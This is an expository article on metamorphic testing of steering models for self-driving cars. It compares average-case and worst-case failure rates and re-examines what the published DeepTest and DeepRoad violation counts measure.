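# Metamorphic Testing of Steering Models: Do Its Failure Rates Measure Average-Case or Worst-Case Robustness?

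## What does a metamorphic test of a steering model check?

Metamorphic testing is a way to test software when nobody knows the correct output in advance. The tester runs the program on two or more related inputs and checks whether the outputs fit together as they should. Since 2017, researchers have applied the method to steering models, neural networks that take images from a car's camera and return a steering angle. The researchers take a recorded picture of a road, add fog to it or tilt it by a few degrees, and count how often the predicted angle changes too much. The count seems to measure robustness, but whether it measures average-case or worst-case robustness depends on details of the test that are easy to overlook.

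### From a picture to an angle

A steering model learns by copying human drivers. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) at the chip maker NVIDIA mounted three cameras behind a car's windshield and recorded about 72 hours of the road and the human driver's steering. During training, the network outputs a steering command for each image, and its weights are adjusted to reduce the squared difference between that command and the driver's. The driver's steering is the only training signal, so nobody has to label lane markings or road edges. After training, the network needs only a single front camera to steer.

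Many metamorphic tests use models from a public contest. The online school Udacity released driving video with recorded steering angles, and entrants had to predict the angle from the images alone (Du, Guo and Simpson, *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition*, 2019). Several entries are still available, including Chauffeur, Rambo, Epoch, Autumn and Komanda. Some use more than one frame at a time, and Chauffeur uses the last 100. Testers have reused these models ever since, so much of this literature describes networks that are about ten years old.

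The steering angle is the angle of the front wheels relative to the direction the car points. On the Udacity scale it runs from −1 to 1, and an output of 1 means 25 degrees, so 0.1 means 2.5 degrees. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, took this conversion from Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), who built DeepTest, a tool for testing these models. Ul Haq and colleagues could find no statement of the unit anywhere else. The two groups also disagree about the sign, with positive meaning right for Ul Haq and colleagues and left for Tian and colleagues. The sign doesn't affect a test that measures only the size of a change, but the unit does, and figures in degrees for these models depend on the assumption that 1 means 25 degrees.

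Ul Haq and colleagues ran three of the models on Udacity's 5,614 test images and compared the outputs with the driver's steering angles. The average error was 0.034 for Autumn, 0.039 for Komanda and 0.055 for Chauffeur, or roughly 0.9 to 1.4 degrees.

### Why nobody can write down the right answer

Every test needs a way to decide whether the output is correct, called an oracle. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, give the example of a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. The tester knows it should return false for 1900 because leap years follow a fixed rule. For most real programs, the right answers are not known beforehand and take a lot of work to find, which is called the oracle problem.

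The correct output of a steering model is hard to specify. A full specification would have to give the right angle for every picture a camera might take, and Tian and colleagues argue that writing one would amount to recreating the logic of a human driver. The driver's recorded angle helps, but it is only one of several acceptable answers, because a car can follow a road safely at slightly different angles. The Udacity driver's steering fluctuates by up to about 3 degrees even where the road is straight, which Ul Haq and colleagues attribute to natural human behavior. A recorded angle also exists only for conditions in which somebody drove. The Udacity test video has only sunny weather, so we don't know how the same driver would have steered on the same bend in fog.

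*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed a way around the problem. They noticed that testers usually learn nothing more from a test once a program passes it, although the program may still contain errors. They suggested building new tests out of the old ones, and the name comes from this evolution of one test into the next. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. On a large network it is hard to check that a route is the shortest. But if every link runs both ways, the shortest route from A to B must be as long as the shortest route from B to A. So the tester runs the program in both directions, and if the lengths differ, the program has an error, even if the tester doesn't know the correct length. The tester can also split the route at a point along it and check that the lengths of the two parts add up to the length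 of the whole.

A rule of this kind, which links a program's outputs on related inputs, is called a metamorphic relation. Testing it can only expose inconsistencies. *Bug or not Bug?* (2023) points out that a program that breaks no relation may still contain faults. For example, a steering model that returned zero for every image would pass every fog test but could not follow a bend.

### One test from start to finish

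For steering, Tian and colleagues proposed that the angle should stay nearly the same when the light or the weather changes, when the picture blurs, or when it shifts or turns slightly. A single test then runs as follows (the numbers are invented):

1. The tester picks a recorded road image, the seed image. It shows a gentle bend in sunshine.
2. The model returns 0.08 for the seed image, which is 2 degrees.
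3. An image-editing program adds fog. Fog is the transformation, and the density the tester picked is its setting.
4. The same model returns 0.20 for the foggy image, which is 5 degrees.
5. The tester compares the 3-degree change with the tolerance, the largest change the test still accepts. Here the tolerance is 2.5 degrees.
6. The change exceeds the tolerance, so the verdict is a violation.

With a tolerance of 4 degrees the same two outputs would have passed. The shortest-route example needs no tolerance, because any difference between the two lengths proves an error. A small change in steering is harmless, so someone has to choose how much to allow. Tian and colleagues note that a tight tolerance flags many harmless changes, while a loose one misses real errors. They allowed the squared error on an altered image to reach a chosen multiple of the model's average squared error on unaltered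 images, which means a less accurate model is allowed larger errors.

The test can compare the model's foggy output with either its output on the seed image or the human driver's steering angle. Comparing the two predictions checks stability and ignores accuracy. If the human driver in the example had held the wheels at 4.5 degrees, the model's foggy answer would have been the better of its two answers, but the test would still report a violation. Tian and colleagues instead compare the output on the altered image with the human angle. This takes accuracy into account, but a model that was already badly wrong on the seed image can then fail the fog test for reasons unrelated to fog.

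### The usual transformations

Tian and colleagues used nine transformations, in three groups based on how they change the pixels. Most later work on steering models starts from a similar list.

| Group | Transformation | What the program does to the image | Settings in the tests of Tian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Brightness | Adds a constant to every pixel value | 10 to 100, in steps of 10 |
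| Light | Contrast | Multiplies every pixel value by a constant | 1.2 to 3.0, in steps of 0.2 |
| Geometry | Rotation | Turns the picture | 3 to 30 degrees, in steps of 3 |
| Geometry | Shift | Moves the picture sideways and vertically | 10 to 100 pixels each way, in steps of 10 |
| Geometry | Scale | Enlarges the picture | 1.5 to 6 times, in steps of 0.5 |
| Geometry | Shear | Slants the picture horizontally | −1.0 to −0.1, in steps of 0.1 |
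| Blur and weather | Blur | Mixes each pixel with its neighbors | Four kinds of filter, most in several sizes |
| Blur and weather | Rain, fog | Layers several Photoshop filters over the picture | – |

The assumption that the correct steering angle stays the same is much safer for some rows than for others. It is uncontroversial for brightness, because lighting does not change the shape of the road. It is less safe for geometric changes. A picture shifted sideways resembles the view from a car that points away from the line of the road, and in such a car the correct angle does change. Bojarski and colleagues relied on this in training when they generated images of a car off-center or turned away from the road and set the target to whatever steering would bring the car back within two seconds. A large "violation" under a large shift may therefore be the response that training was meant to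 produce. Tian and colleagues similarly concede that after a 30-degree rotation, there is no simple way to define the correct output without knowing what the picture contains.

Newer work has added to the list. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique, 2025) used an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, to redraw a scene in snow while keeping the direction of the lane, and again allowed the output to vary within a fixed margin. It tested a steering model with NVIDIA's 2016 design. *AutoMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used language models to derive relations from German and Californian traffic rules, some of which require the output to change. If the test adds a red light at an intersection, the car should slow down. That relation applies only to systems that control speed, and the contest models output only a steering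 angle.

### From a count to a rate

A count of violations means little without the number of tests. Five hundred violations would be alarming in 1,000 tests and close to negligible in a million, and a tester can raise the count simply by running more tests. The best-known result from Tian and colleagues, thousands of erroneous behaviors, is such a count. Tests also multiply quickly. In one experiment, they applied seven transformations at ten settings each to 1,000 seed images, which made 70,000 altered images.

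Dividing the count by the number of tests gives a rate. *Diverse Sequential Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Luu and colleagues, November 2025) uses the standard definition, in which each test is a group made up of an original input and the follow-up inputs derived from it. The rate is the fraction of groups with a violation.

A violation rate is hard to interpret without knowing the threshold for counting a violation. Liu and colleagues applied 75 new relations to Chauffeur, some about weather and light and others about the position or color of a car ahead, and averaged the violation rates. With the same model and road images, the average was 37.8% at a threshold of 0.01, 22.0% at 0.02, 7.3% at 0.05 and 0.4% at 0.2. They chose 0.02 as a fair balance. For relations under which the angle should stay the same, their measure is half the change in angle, so 0.02 corresponds to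 a change of 0.04, or 1 degree on the Udacity scale. That is less than Chauffeur's average error against the human driver on unmodified sunny images, so the test is strict, and a 22% violation rate does not mean that the car would be in trouble 22% of the time.

The rate also depends on how the tester picks the changes. *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026) tests models that interpret images for underwater robots. For one of them, BLIP, single relations chosen at random led to violations in 37.8% of cases, while single relations chosen by a search algorithm led to violations in 92.8% for the same model.

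### Two kinds of robustness

Research on image classifiers, networks that name the object in a picture, has separate terms for these situations. Corruption robustness is average performance on ordinary image damage, such as noise, blur, fog or changed brightness, that nobody tailored to the model. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced a benchmark that tests every classifier on the same 75 corruptions (15 types of damage at five strengths each).

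Adversarial robustness is a model's performance when someone changes each image specifically to make that model fail, usually within a limit that keeps the change small. It describes the worst case within that limit. Such a change may be very unlikely to occur by chance.

Metamorphic tests of steering models have features of both average-case and worst-case testing. Fog, blur, brightness and contrast are all on Hendrycks and Dietterich's list, and Tian and colleagues distinguish their work from adversarial attacks because they look for realistic conditions. But they also looked for rare corner cases, and part of their tool searches through combinations of transformations, although it keeps those that activate new neurons and does not aim directly at large steering errors. A violation rate of 20% could therefore mean that the model fails a fifth of the time in ordinary bad conditions, or that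 a determined search found a bad setting for a fifth of the images. Which of these does a published violation rate resemble, if either?

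## How do average-case and worst-case failure rates differ?

Suppose a tester runs a steering model on every road image in a set, at every setting on a list, and records whether the model broke the metamorphic relation each time. The results form a table with one row per image and one column per setting. The tester can compute both an average-case and a worst-case failure rate from this table, and the two can differ greatly even though the model, images and tolerance are the same.

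For a steering model f, a transformation T and a tolerance t, image x gives a violation at setting s if |f(T(x, s)) − f(x)| > t. We define v(x, s) as 1 if there is a violation and 0 otherwise. All the rates below use the same tolerance because they depend on it.

### Four rates from one table

Here is an invented example with four images and five settings. A 1 marks a violation.

| Image | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Setting 4 | Setting 5 | Share of settings that fail |
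|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 20% |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 40% |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Share of images that fail | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% | 50% | 20% |

Four different failure rates come out of it:

- The fixed-setting rate is the average of v(x, s) over the images at one setting s chosen in advance, so it describes a single column. It is 0% at setting 1 and 50% at setting 5.
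- The average-case rate is the average of v(x, s) over both images and settings. There are 4 violations in 20 tests, which makes 20%.
- The worst-setting rate is the highest fixed-setting rate. Setting 5 is the worst, and it gives 50%.
- The per-image worst-case rate takes the maximum of v(x, s) over the settings for each image and then averages over the images. A, B and C each fail somewhere, so it is 75%.

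The average-case rate depends on how common each setting is. The 20% figure assumes that all five are equally common. If setting 1 made up 60% of cases and the others 10% each, the rate would be 10%. If setting 5 made up the 60% instead, it would be 35%. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that testers rarely know the true distribution, and that the uniform and bell-shaped distributions common in the literature are only illustrations. A tester who pools results from a grid of settings has also chosen a distribution, perhaps without meaning to. With rotations of 3, 6, 9 and so on up to 30 degrees, a 30-degree tilt counts as much as a 3-degree tilt.

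Neither worst-case rate needs a distribution, but both depend heavily on which settings the tester allows. If the tester adds a sixth setting with fog so thick that the model fails on every image, both worst-case rates rise to 100%, while the average-case rate rises only to 33% (8 violations in 24 tests).

### Why the rates come in a fixed order

The worst-setting rate is the largest of the fixed-setting rates. The average-case rate is a weighted average of those rates, so it cannot exceed the worst-setting rate.

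For the per-image worst-case rate, call the worst setting s*. For any image x, v(x, s*) is at most the maximum of v(x, s) over all settings, because s* is one of those settings. Now average both sides over the images. The left side becomes the worst-setting rate and the right side becomes the per-image worst-case rate. Therefore:

fixed-setting rate and average-case rate ≤ worst-setting rate ≤ per-image worst-case rate

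The failure rate at a fixed setting can be higher or lower than the average-case rate. In the example, the average-case rate is 20%, while the rate is 0% at setting 1 and 50% at setting 5.

The argument assumes that a given setting is equally likely for every image, which can be false outside the laboratory. Wang and colleagues note that noise may be stronger in dark parts of an image, and that motion blur may depend on an object's speed. If image C always came with setting 2, and A and B always came with setting 5, the average failure rate over the image-setting pairs that actually occur would be 75%. That is above the worst-setting rate, but the average still could not exceed the per-image worst-case rate.

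The two worst-case rates are equal when every image that fails at any setting also fails at the worst one. Fog might come close to this. If a model that fails on an image in thin fog also fails on it in all thicker fog, then testing only the thickest fog gives the per-image worst-case rate. Rotation probably behaves differently, because the model may fail on one image only when it tilts left and on another only when it tilts right, so no single angle produces both failures. C is an example of this in the table, and if it never failed, both worst-case rates would be 50%.

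An average-case failure rate does not determine the worst-case rate. Suppose the average is 2% over 50 equally common settings. If 2% of the images fail at all 50 settings and the rest never fail, the per-image worst-case rate (the share of images that fail at one or more settings) is also 2%. If every image fails at exactly one setting, the per-image worst-case rate is 100%, though the failure rate at the worst single setting is still 2% when the failures are spread evenly over the settings. Calculating the per-image worst-case rate therefore requires the results for each image.

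Averaging over relations also hides large differences in their failure rates. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), the average failure rate over 36 relations was 18%, but the rates for single relations ranged from 0% to 80%.

### The definitions used for image classifiers

Hendrycks and Dietterich formally defined three kinds of robustness. In the formulas below, f(x) is the label a classifier gives to image x, y is the correct label, and P is the probability over images drawn from the test distribution.

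- Corruption robustness is the average, over corruptions c, of P(f(c(x)) = y).
- Perturbation robustness is the average, over small changes e, of P(f(e(x)) = f(x)).
- Adversarial robustness is the minimum, over changes d smaller than a budget b, of P(f(x + d) = y).

All three are success rates, so the matching failure rate is one minus the value. In the first two, the weight of each corruption or change is meant to approximate how often it occurs in the real world. (Their benchmark itself gives five strengths of each corruption equal weight.)

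Perturbation robustness tests the metamorphic relation that the label should stay the same after a change e, and averages the result over changes. If v(x, e) = 1 when f(e(x)) ≠ f(x) and 0 otherwise, then one minus perturbation robustness equals the average-case rate from the table. A steering model outputs a number, so the condition f(e(x)) = f(x) becomes |f(e(x)) − f(x)| ≤ t, and the rest of the definition stays the same. Corruption robustness instead compares the output with the correct label, much as Tian and colleagues compared steering angles with the human driver's.

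To measure perturbation robustness, Hendrycks and Dietterich built sequences of more than 30 frames from each image and counted how often the predicted label flipped. For random noise, they compared every altered frame with the original. For changes that build up gradually, such as a slow tilt, they compared each frame with the one before. Under the second method, a classifier that switches to a wrong label halfway through a sequence and stays there has flipped once in about 30 comparisons, or 3%, though its label differs from the original for half the sequence. A steering test that compared consecutive frames would miss slow drift in the same way. If the angle moved by 1 degree per frame, no step would exceed a tolerance of 2.5 degrees, but after ten frames the angle would be off by 10 degrees.

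In their formula for adversarial robustness, the minimum stands outside the probability. Read literally, the formula gives the accuracy under the single change d that does the most damage when applied to every image, which is one minus the worst-setting rate. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) instead takes the most damaging change for each image and then averages the loss over images. With a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this average is the per-image worst-case rate. On the table above, the literal formula gives a robustness of 50%, and the per-image version gives 25%.

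Most work on adversarial attacks looks for the worst change to each image separately. Hendrycks and Dietterich probably had this in mind too, since they describe the changes as tailored to the classifier and call the formula only a common way to write the idea. Read literally, the formula applies one change to every image, a case that other papers have studied. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that a single, nearly invisible change can make a leading classifier mislabel most natural images, so the failure rate at the worst single setting can be high as well.

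In the same year as DeepTest, *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) defined a worst-case condition for steering. A model is locally t-safe for an image x if no allowed setting c of the transformation T changes the model's output by more than t, that is, if |f(T(x, c)) − f(x)| ≤ t for every c. A single violating setting makes the image unsafe, however rare that setting is. The per-image worst-case rate is therefore the share of test images that are not locally t-safe. The definition also covers adversarial attacks as a special case, in which the transformation adds an arbitrary small change to the pixels.

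To show that an image is safe, the tester has to check every allowed setting. Testing ten angles may reveal a failure, but finding none doesn't prove the image safe, because the model may fail at an angle between two of them. Pixel values are whole numbers, so a range of angles produces only a finite number of different images. This let Pei and colleagues check rotations exhaustively on four steering models, among others.

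### Measures between the average and the worst

Let p(x) be the share of settings at which image x fails. In the example, p(x) is 20% for A, 40% for B, 20% for C and 0% for D. The average-case rate is the average of p(x) over all images. The per-image worst-case rate is the share of images with p(x) above zero, so an image that fails at one setting in a million counts as much as one that always fails.

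Robey and colleagues regard the per-image worst-case rate as too conservative, since a few rare changes can determine the result. Their alternative, probabilistic robustness, counts an image as failed only if more than a share ρ of the changes make it fail. With ρ = 20%, images A and C pass because each fails on exactly 20% of the changes. Only B fails, so the failure rate is 25%. With ρ = 0, the rate equals the per-image worst-case rate of 75%, and with ρ = 40% it drops to zero. The tester has to pick ρ, which is the largest share of failing changes an image can have and still pass.

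On real classifiers, the choice of measure makes an enormous difference. Robey and colleagues tested a classifier with ordinary training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and allowed each pixel to change by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255:

| Test | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 5.6% |
| Random changes, average over 100 draws per image | 8.7% |
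| Images that fail on more than 10% of random changes | 13.7% |
| Images that fail on more than 1% of random changes | 20.8% |
| A search for a damaging change to each image | 98.75% |

Almost every photograph has a small change that makes the classifier fail, but random draws seldom hit it, so the classifier looks decent on average and useless in the worst case.

The choice of denominator also affects such figures. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 229 trained models, reported an average-case success rate of 97.6% for an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, compared with 91.3% in Robey and colleagues. *PRBench* left out photographs that the model got wrong before any change, because it does not count keeping a wrong answer as robustness. The classifier was right on 94.85% of the unaltered photographs, so counting the excluded ones as failures would lower its rate to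 92.6%, which explains most of the difference.

Testers without a search algorithm often use worst-of-k, which draws k random settings for each image and keeps the worst result. If one random setting fails on image x with probability p(x), worst-of-k catches a failure on x with probability 1 − (1 − p(x))^k. When settings are equally likely and can repeat, k = 2 gives 36% for A, 64% for B, 36% for C and 0% for D, an average of 34%. The average rises to 57% at k = 5, which is above the worst-setting rate of 50%, and to 69% at k = 10. It approaches 75% as k grows.

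The worst-of-k failure rate approaches the worst-case rate slowly when failures are rare. If an image fails at 1% of settings, ten random draws catch the failure less than 10% of the time, and a 95% chance of catching it takes about 300 draws. A worst-of-10 rate therefore misses most rare failures, and calling it "the worst case" is misleading.

Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, proposed the L^q measures, which range from the average case to the worst case. For each image, they raise the loss under each change to the power q, average over the changes, and take the q-th root. At q = 1 this is the ordinary average. As q grows, the largest losses dominate, and in the limit only the worst one counts. If the loss is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, an image scores p(x) to the power 1/q. The example gives 20% at q = 1, 38% at q = 2 and 65% at q = 10,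 approaching 75% as q grows. The 38% isn't a share of images or of tests, and Robey and colleagues object that q has no clear relationship to how robust a model is.

Rice and colleagues also measured how much the gap between average and worst loss depends on the kind of change. For small changes to the pixels of CIFAR-10 photographs, an ordinary classifier's average loss was 0.45 and its worst was 18.1, about 40 times as high. When they allowed only flips, rotations of up to 10 degrees, slight scaling and small crops, the average loss was again 0.45 but the worst was 5.6, or 12.5 times as high. The second comparison is more relevant to metamorphic tests, which also turn and shift pictures. Rotation has one parameter, the angle, while a change to every pixel has thousands, so there are far fewer possible rotations that could cause a high loss. The 5.6 came from random sampling on 1,000 images,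 so a more thorough search might find a higher loss.

More recently, Wang and colleagues tried to deal with the missing distribution by searching a set of allowed distributions for the one under which the model fails most often. They prove that the resulting score lies between adversarial and average-case robustness, and that letting the distribution depend on the image cannot raise it. The same reasoning explains the ordering of the worst-setting and per-image worst-case rates. With pixel changes of up to 16/255, one CIFAR-10 classifier had a success rate of 97% under uniform random noise, 76% under the worst distribution they found, and 0% under a strong attack.

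Their measurements don't always agree with the proof. In another of their comparisons, the success rate was 73% when the distribution ignored the image and 84% when it could depend on the image, though the extra freedom should have lowered the rate. The search over image-dependent distributions must have missed worse ones. Any worst-case failure rate found by a search may likewise be too low, since a better search can only raise it.

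The choice between the two goals also affects training. Adversarial training trains a model on changes selected to fool it. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) gives less weight to the most extreme of those changes, which keeps the model from concentrating on rare worst cases. In the paper's experiments, this consistently raised the probability that a random change won't fool the model.

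Hardly any of this work concerns steering. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) lists fifteen papers that estimate probabilistic measures. Two handle changes such as rotation and shifting, and only one covers models that output a number. The idea is easy to apply to steering, since a tester only has to replace "the label changed" with "the angle moved by more than the tolerance". A test that records v(x, s) for every image and setting can then report an average, a worst case and anything in between from the same runs.

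## What did the published tests of steering models count?

Tian and colleagues had the data for such a table. They altered 1,000 road images with seven transformations at ten settings each and ran three Udacity models on the results. In their released code, ARiSE-Lab's *DeepTest*, the script for Chauffeur writes one row per test with the image, the setting, the model's prediction and the human driver's angle. But the main published result is a total of 6,339 erroneous behaviors, and working out what kind of failure rate that total could correspond to takes some work.

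### The relation and the filter

The three models are Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, which came second, third and sixth in the contest. Rambo takes the differences between consecutive frames as input, and Epoch takes a single image. Epoch's trained weights were not public, so Tian and colleagues trained the model themselves.

An altered image passes the test if

(human angle − predicted angle)² ≤ λ × MSE

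MSE is the model's mean squared error on unaltered images, and λ is a number the tester picks. With λ = 5, the model's error on an altered image may be up to √5, or about 2.2, times its typical error on unaltered images.

Tian and colleagues also filter the results for the seven simple transformations (all except fog and rain). For each setting, such as a rotation of 12 degrees, they compute the model's mean squared error over all images altered that way. If it differs from the error on unaltered images by more than a threshold ε, they leave the whole setting out of the count. They don't apply this filter to fog, rain or the images from a search that combines transformations.

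At λ = 5 and ε = 0.03, the violations are distributed as follows:

| Transformation | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven simple transformations | 152 | 129 | 49 | 330 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 | 741 |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 | 4,448 |
| Combined transformations from the search | 89 | 65 | 666 | 820 |
| Total | 1,092 | 393 | 4,854 | 6,339 |

Rambo in fog accounts for 65% of all violations. Both tables in Tian and colleagues' paper give 741 violations for rain and 4,448 for fog, and the per-model figures add up only to these totals, but the running text swaps them. Tian and colleagues also checked the violations by hand and judged 130 to be false alarms.

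The count depends strongly on λ:

| λ | Simple transformations (ε = 0.03) | Fog | Rain | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 | 1,148 |
| 2 | 6,778 | 6,503 | 2,650 | 1,026 |
| 5 | 330 | 4,448 | 741 | 820 |
| 10 | 3 | 2,801 | 63 | 597 |

Raising λ from 1 to 10 makes the largest accepted error about three times as large. Fog violations fall by about the same factor, but rain violations fall to about a hundredth. Fog therefore has 1.5 times as many violations as rain at λ = 1 and 44 times as many at λ = 10. At least in Rambo, rain apparently causes many moderate errors, while fog causes large ones. The published count for simple transformations at λ = 4 and ε = 0.05 can't be right. It is 4,884, compared with 3,376 at λ = 3, and a looser tolerance cannot create violations. The fog count for λ = 4 is also 4,884, so this is probably a copying error.

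### Counts without a denominator

Tian and colleagues don't give the number of foggy images, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from the 4,448 failures in fog. Rambo failed 4,112 foggy tests, so there were at least that many. If the other models ran on the same foggy images, Chauffeur failed on at most 4.9% of them and Epoch on at most 3.3%, while Rambo could have failed on every one.

Some of these violations would have happened without fog, because the models also miss the human driver's angle on some unaltered images. If the errors followed a bell curve, 2.5% of unaltered images would break the relation at λ = 5, and 32% would break it at λ = 1. The published counts don't subtract such a baseline, so Epoch may break the relation hardly more often on foggy images than on unaltered ones.

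Tian and colleagues argue that the violations are serious because the average error was 0.41 on the violating images and only 0.035 on the same images before the change. But this comparison adds little, because the test selects images with large errors, so their average error will always be large.

The paper describes the 1,000 seed images as a random choice from the test set, but for Chauffeur, the script from ARiSE-Lab takes 1,000 consecutive frames of one recording. At Udacity's 20 frames per second, that is 50 seconds of driving. Chauffeur does need an unbroken sequence, because it uses the last 100 frames. But neighboring frames are nearly identical, and a model that fails on one will often fail on the next 20, so 100 violations may come from only a few places on the road.

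### Was the tolerance 3.4 degrees or 13.7?

The mean squared errors published for Rambo (0.05), Chauffeur (0.06) and Epoch (0.10) are almost certainly root mean squared errors, the square roots of the quantity in the formula. The Udacity contest ranked its entries by root mean squared error, and Ul Haq and colleagues list Chauffeur's contest result as 0.058 on that measure, though they got 0.092 when they ran the model themselves. ARiSE-Lab's scripts print a number labeled "mse", but the function that computes it takes the square root before returning the result.

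The difference matters because the tolerance depends on this number. With λ = 5 and 25 degrees to one unit of output, the largest accepted errors are:

| Model | Published error | Tolerance if this is a root mean squared error | Tolerance if this is a mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rambo | 0.05 | 2.8 degrees | 12.5 degrees |
| Chauffeur | 0.06 | 3.4 degrees | 13.7 degrees |
| Epoch | 0.10 | 5.6 degrees | 17.7 degrees |

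The smaller tolerances apply if Tian and colleagues used the true mean squared error when they counted violations, and the larger ones apply if they put 0.06 into the formula without squaring it. The published numbers are not enough to tell which they did. An error of more than 13.7 degrees, over half of the maximum steering angle, would be dangerous on almost any road, but an error of 3.4 degrees is close to the 3 degrees by which the human driver's steering fluctuates on straight stretches.

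It is also unclear whether the degrees measure the angle of the steering wheel or of the front wheels. The released code takes the labels for one recording from a field named "steering_wheel_angle" and doesn't divide them by 25, although the paper describes that step. A steering wheel turns much further than the front wheels, so if the labels are steering wheel angles, the car would turn less than these figures suggest.

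Epoch, the least accurate model, has the loosest tolerance in both columns. If the published numbers are root mean squared errors, Epoch can be wrong by twice as many degrees as Rambo before a violation counts. Rambo's tight tolerance doesn't explain its failures in fog. At λ = 10, its tolerance is 4.0 degrees, which is looser than Chauffeur's at λ = 5. The other models had only 336 fog violations between them at λ = 5 and can't have more at λ = 10, so at least 2,465 of the 2,801 fog violations at λ = 10 are Rambo's. Rambo's input is only the differences between frames, and fog weakens contrast, which may be why it fails so often there.

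### What the filter removes

Tian and colleagues used the filter with the sensible aim of counting errors only where the human driver's steering angle was still a fair answer, which it may not be after a strong rotation of the image.

But the filter uses the model's average error, which also rises when the model fails. For example, brightening a picture never changes the correct steering angle, so if the average error jumps at some brightness level, the model is at fault. The filter drops that level anyway. In the table of images and settings from the previous section, this amounts to deleting the columns with the most failures before adding up the rest. At the remaining settings, the model does well on average and fails on a few images.

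The number of violations depends heavily on the threshold ε. At λ = 5, the simple transformations give 95 violations with ε = 0.01 and 641 with ε = 0.05. If the errors in the filter are also root mean squared errors, then at ε = 0.03 the filter drops a setting once Chauffeur's typical error grows from 1.5 to about 2.25 degrees, which is a mild deterioration.

Fog would probably have failed this filter. In a separate retraining experiment, Epoch's error was 0.10 on unaltered images and 0.18 on foggy ones, a gap of 0.08, which is well above the filter's limit of 0.03. Because fog, rain and the search are exempt, 95% of the 6,339 violations come from unfiltered images.

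### A search for unused neurons

The 820 violations in the last group come from a search guided by neuron coverage, which is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test image activates. A neuron counts as active if its output, scaled relative to the rest of its layer, exceeds 0.2. The search works as follows:

1. It takes one of 100 seed images.
2. It draws two transformations at random, with random settings, and applies them.
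3. It checks whether the new image activates any neuron that no earlier image has activated.
4. If so, it keeps the image, gives priority to the same transformations in later attempts, and continues from the altered image.
5. If not, it tries again. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it goes back to an earlier image.

The 100 seed images activated 46% of the neurons in Chauffeur's image-processing network. Applying the seven transformations at ten settings each produced 7,000 images, which activated 75%. The search activated 88% with only 254 images.

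The 254 images are not a random sample from any distribution of driving conditions. Whether the search keeps an image depends on which images came before it, so it may reject an image that it would have kept earlier. The search also creates new images by altering the ones it kept, so the set drifts toward images with several alterations.

The search doesn't look for the worst case either, because the steering angle doesn't affect which images it keeps. Tian and colleagues defend coverage as a guide by showing that it is correlated with the steering angle, but the correlation is weak for Chauffeur (−0.10) and Rambo (−0.11) and strong only for Epoch (0.78). A correlation with the angle also isn't a correlation with the error, since an image can activate new neurons while the model still steers correctly.

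The search produced 254 images for Chauffeur, 221 for Epoch and 864 for Rambo. If the violations come from these images, which seems likely, the failure rates at λ = 5 are 35%, 29% and 77%. These rates are high, but the images combine changes that no filter checked, and there is no comparison with randomly combined changes. We therefore don't know how much coverage contributed to the failures.

The released script for Chauffeur also differs from the published algorithm. It draws two transformations but applies the second to the original image, which erases the effect of the first. The erased transformation is the one with priority, so the memory of successful transformations has no effect. Changes still accumulate over several rounds.

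In a study with the US standards institute NIST, Toohey, Raunak and Binkley (2021) also altered images realistically and examined the effect on neuron coverage and on a driving network's output. They describe coverage as a hypothesized measure of how well a set of tests uncovers failures. Coverage measures how much of the network the tests use, so it can't replace any of the failure rates.

### Snow and rain from an image generator

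DeepTest simulates rain by drawing lines over a sunny picture. To produce more convincing weather, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, trained an image generator on 1,000 frames from a YouTube video of driving in heavy snow, 1,000 from one of hard rain, and sunny Udacity frames. The generator learns to compress a sunny and a snowy picture of the same scene into the same internal code. To add snow, it compresses a sunny frame and then decompresses it with the part of the network that draws snowy scenes. Another network learns to tell generated pictures from real ones, which pushes the generator toward realistic results.

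DeepRoad's relation compares the model's steering angle on the snowy frame with its angle on the sunny one, and counts a violation if they differ by more than a fixed bound. It does not use the human driver's angle, so a badly trained model gets the same tolerance as a good one.

| Weather | Model | Over 10 degrees | Over 20 | Over 30 | Over 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | Autumn | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
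| Snow | Chauffeur | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Snow | Rwightman | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Rain | Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Rain | Chauffeur | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rain | Rwightman | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

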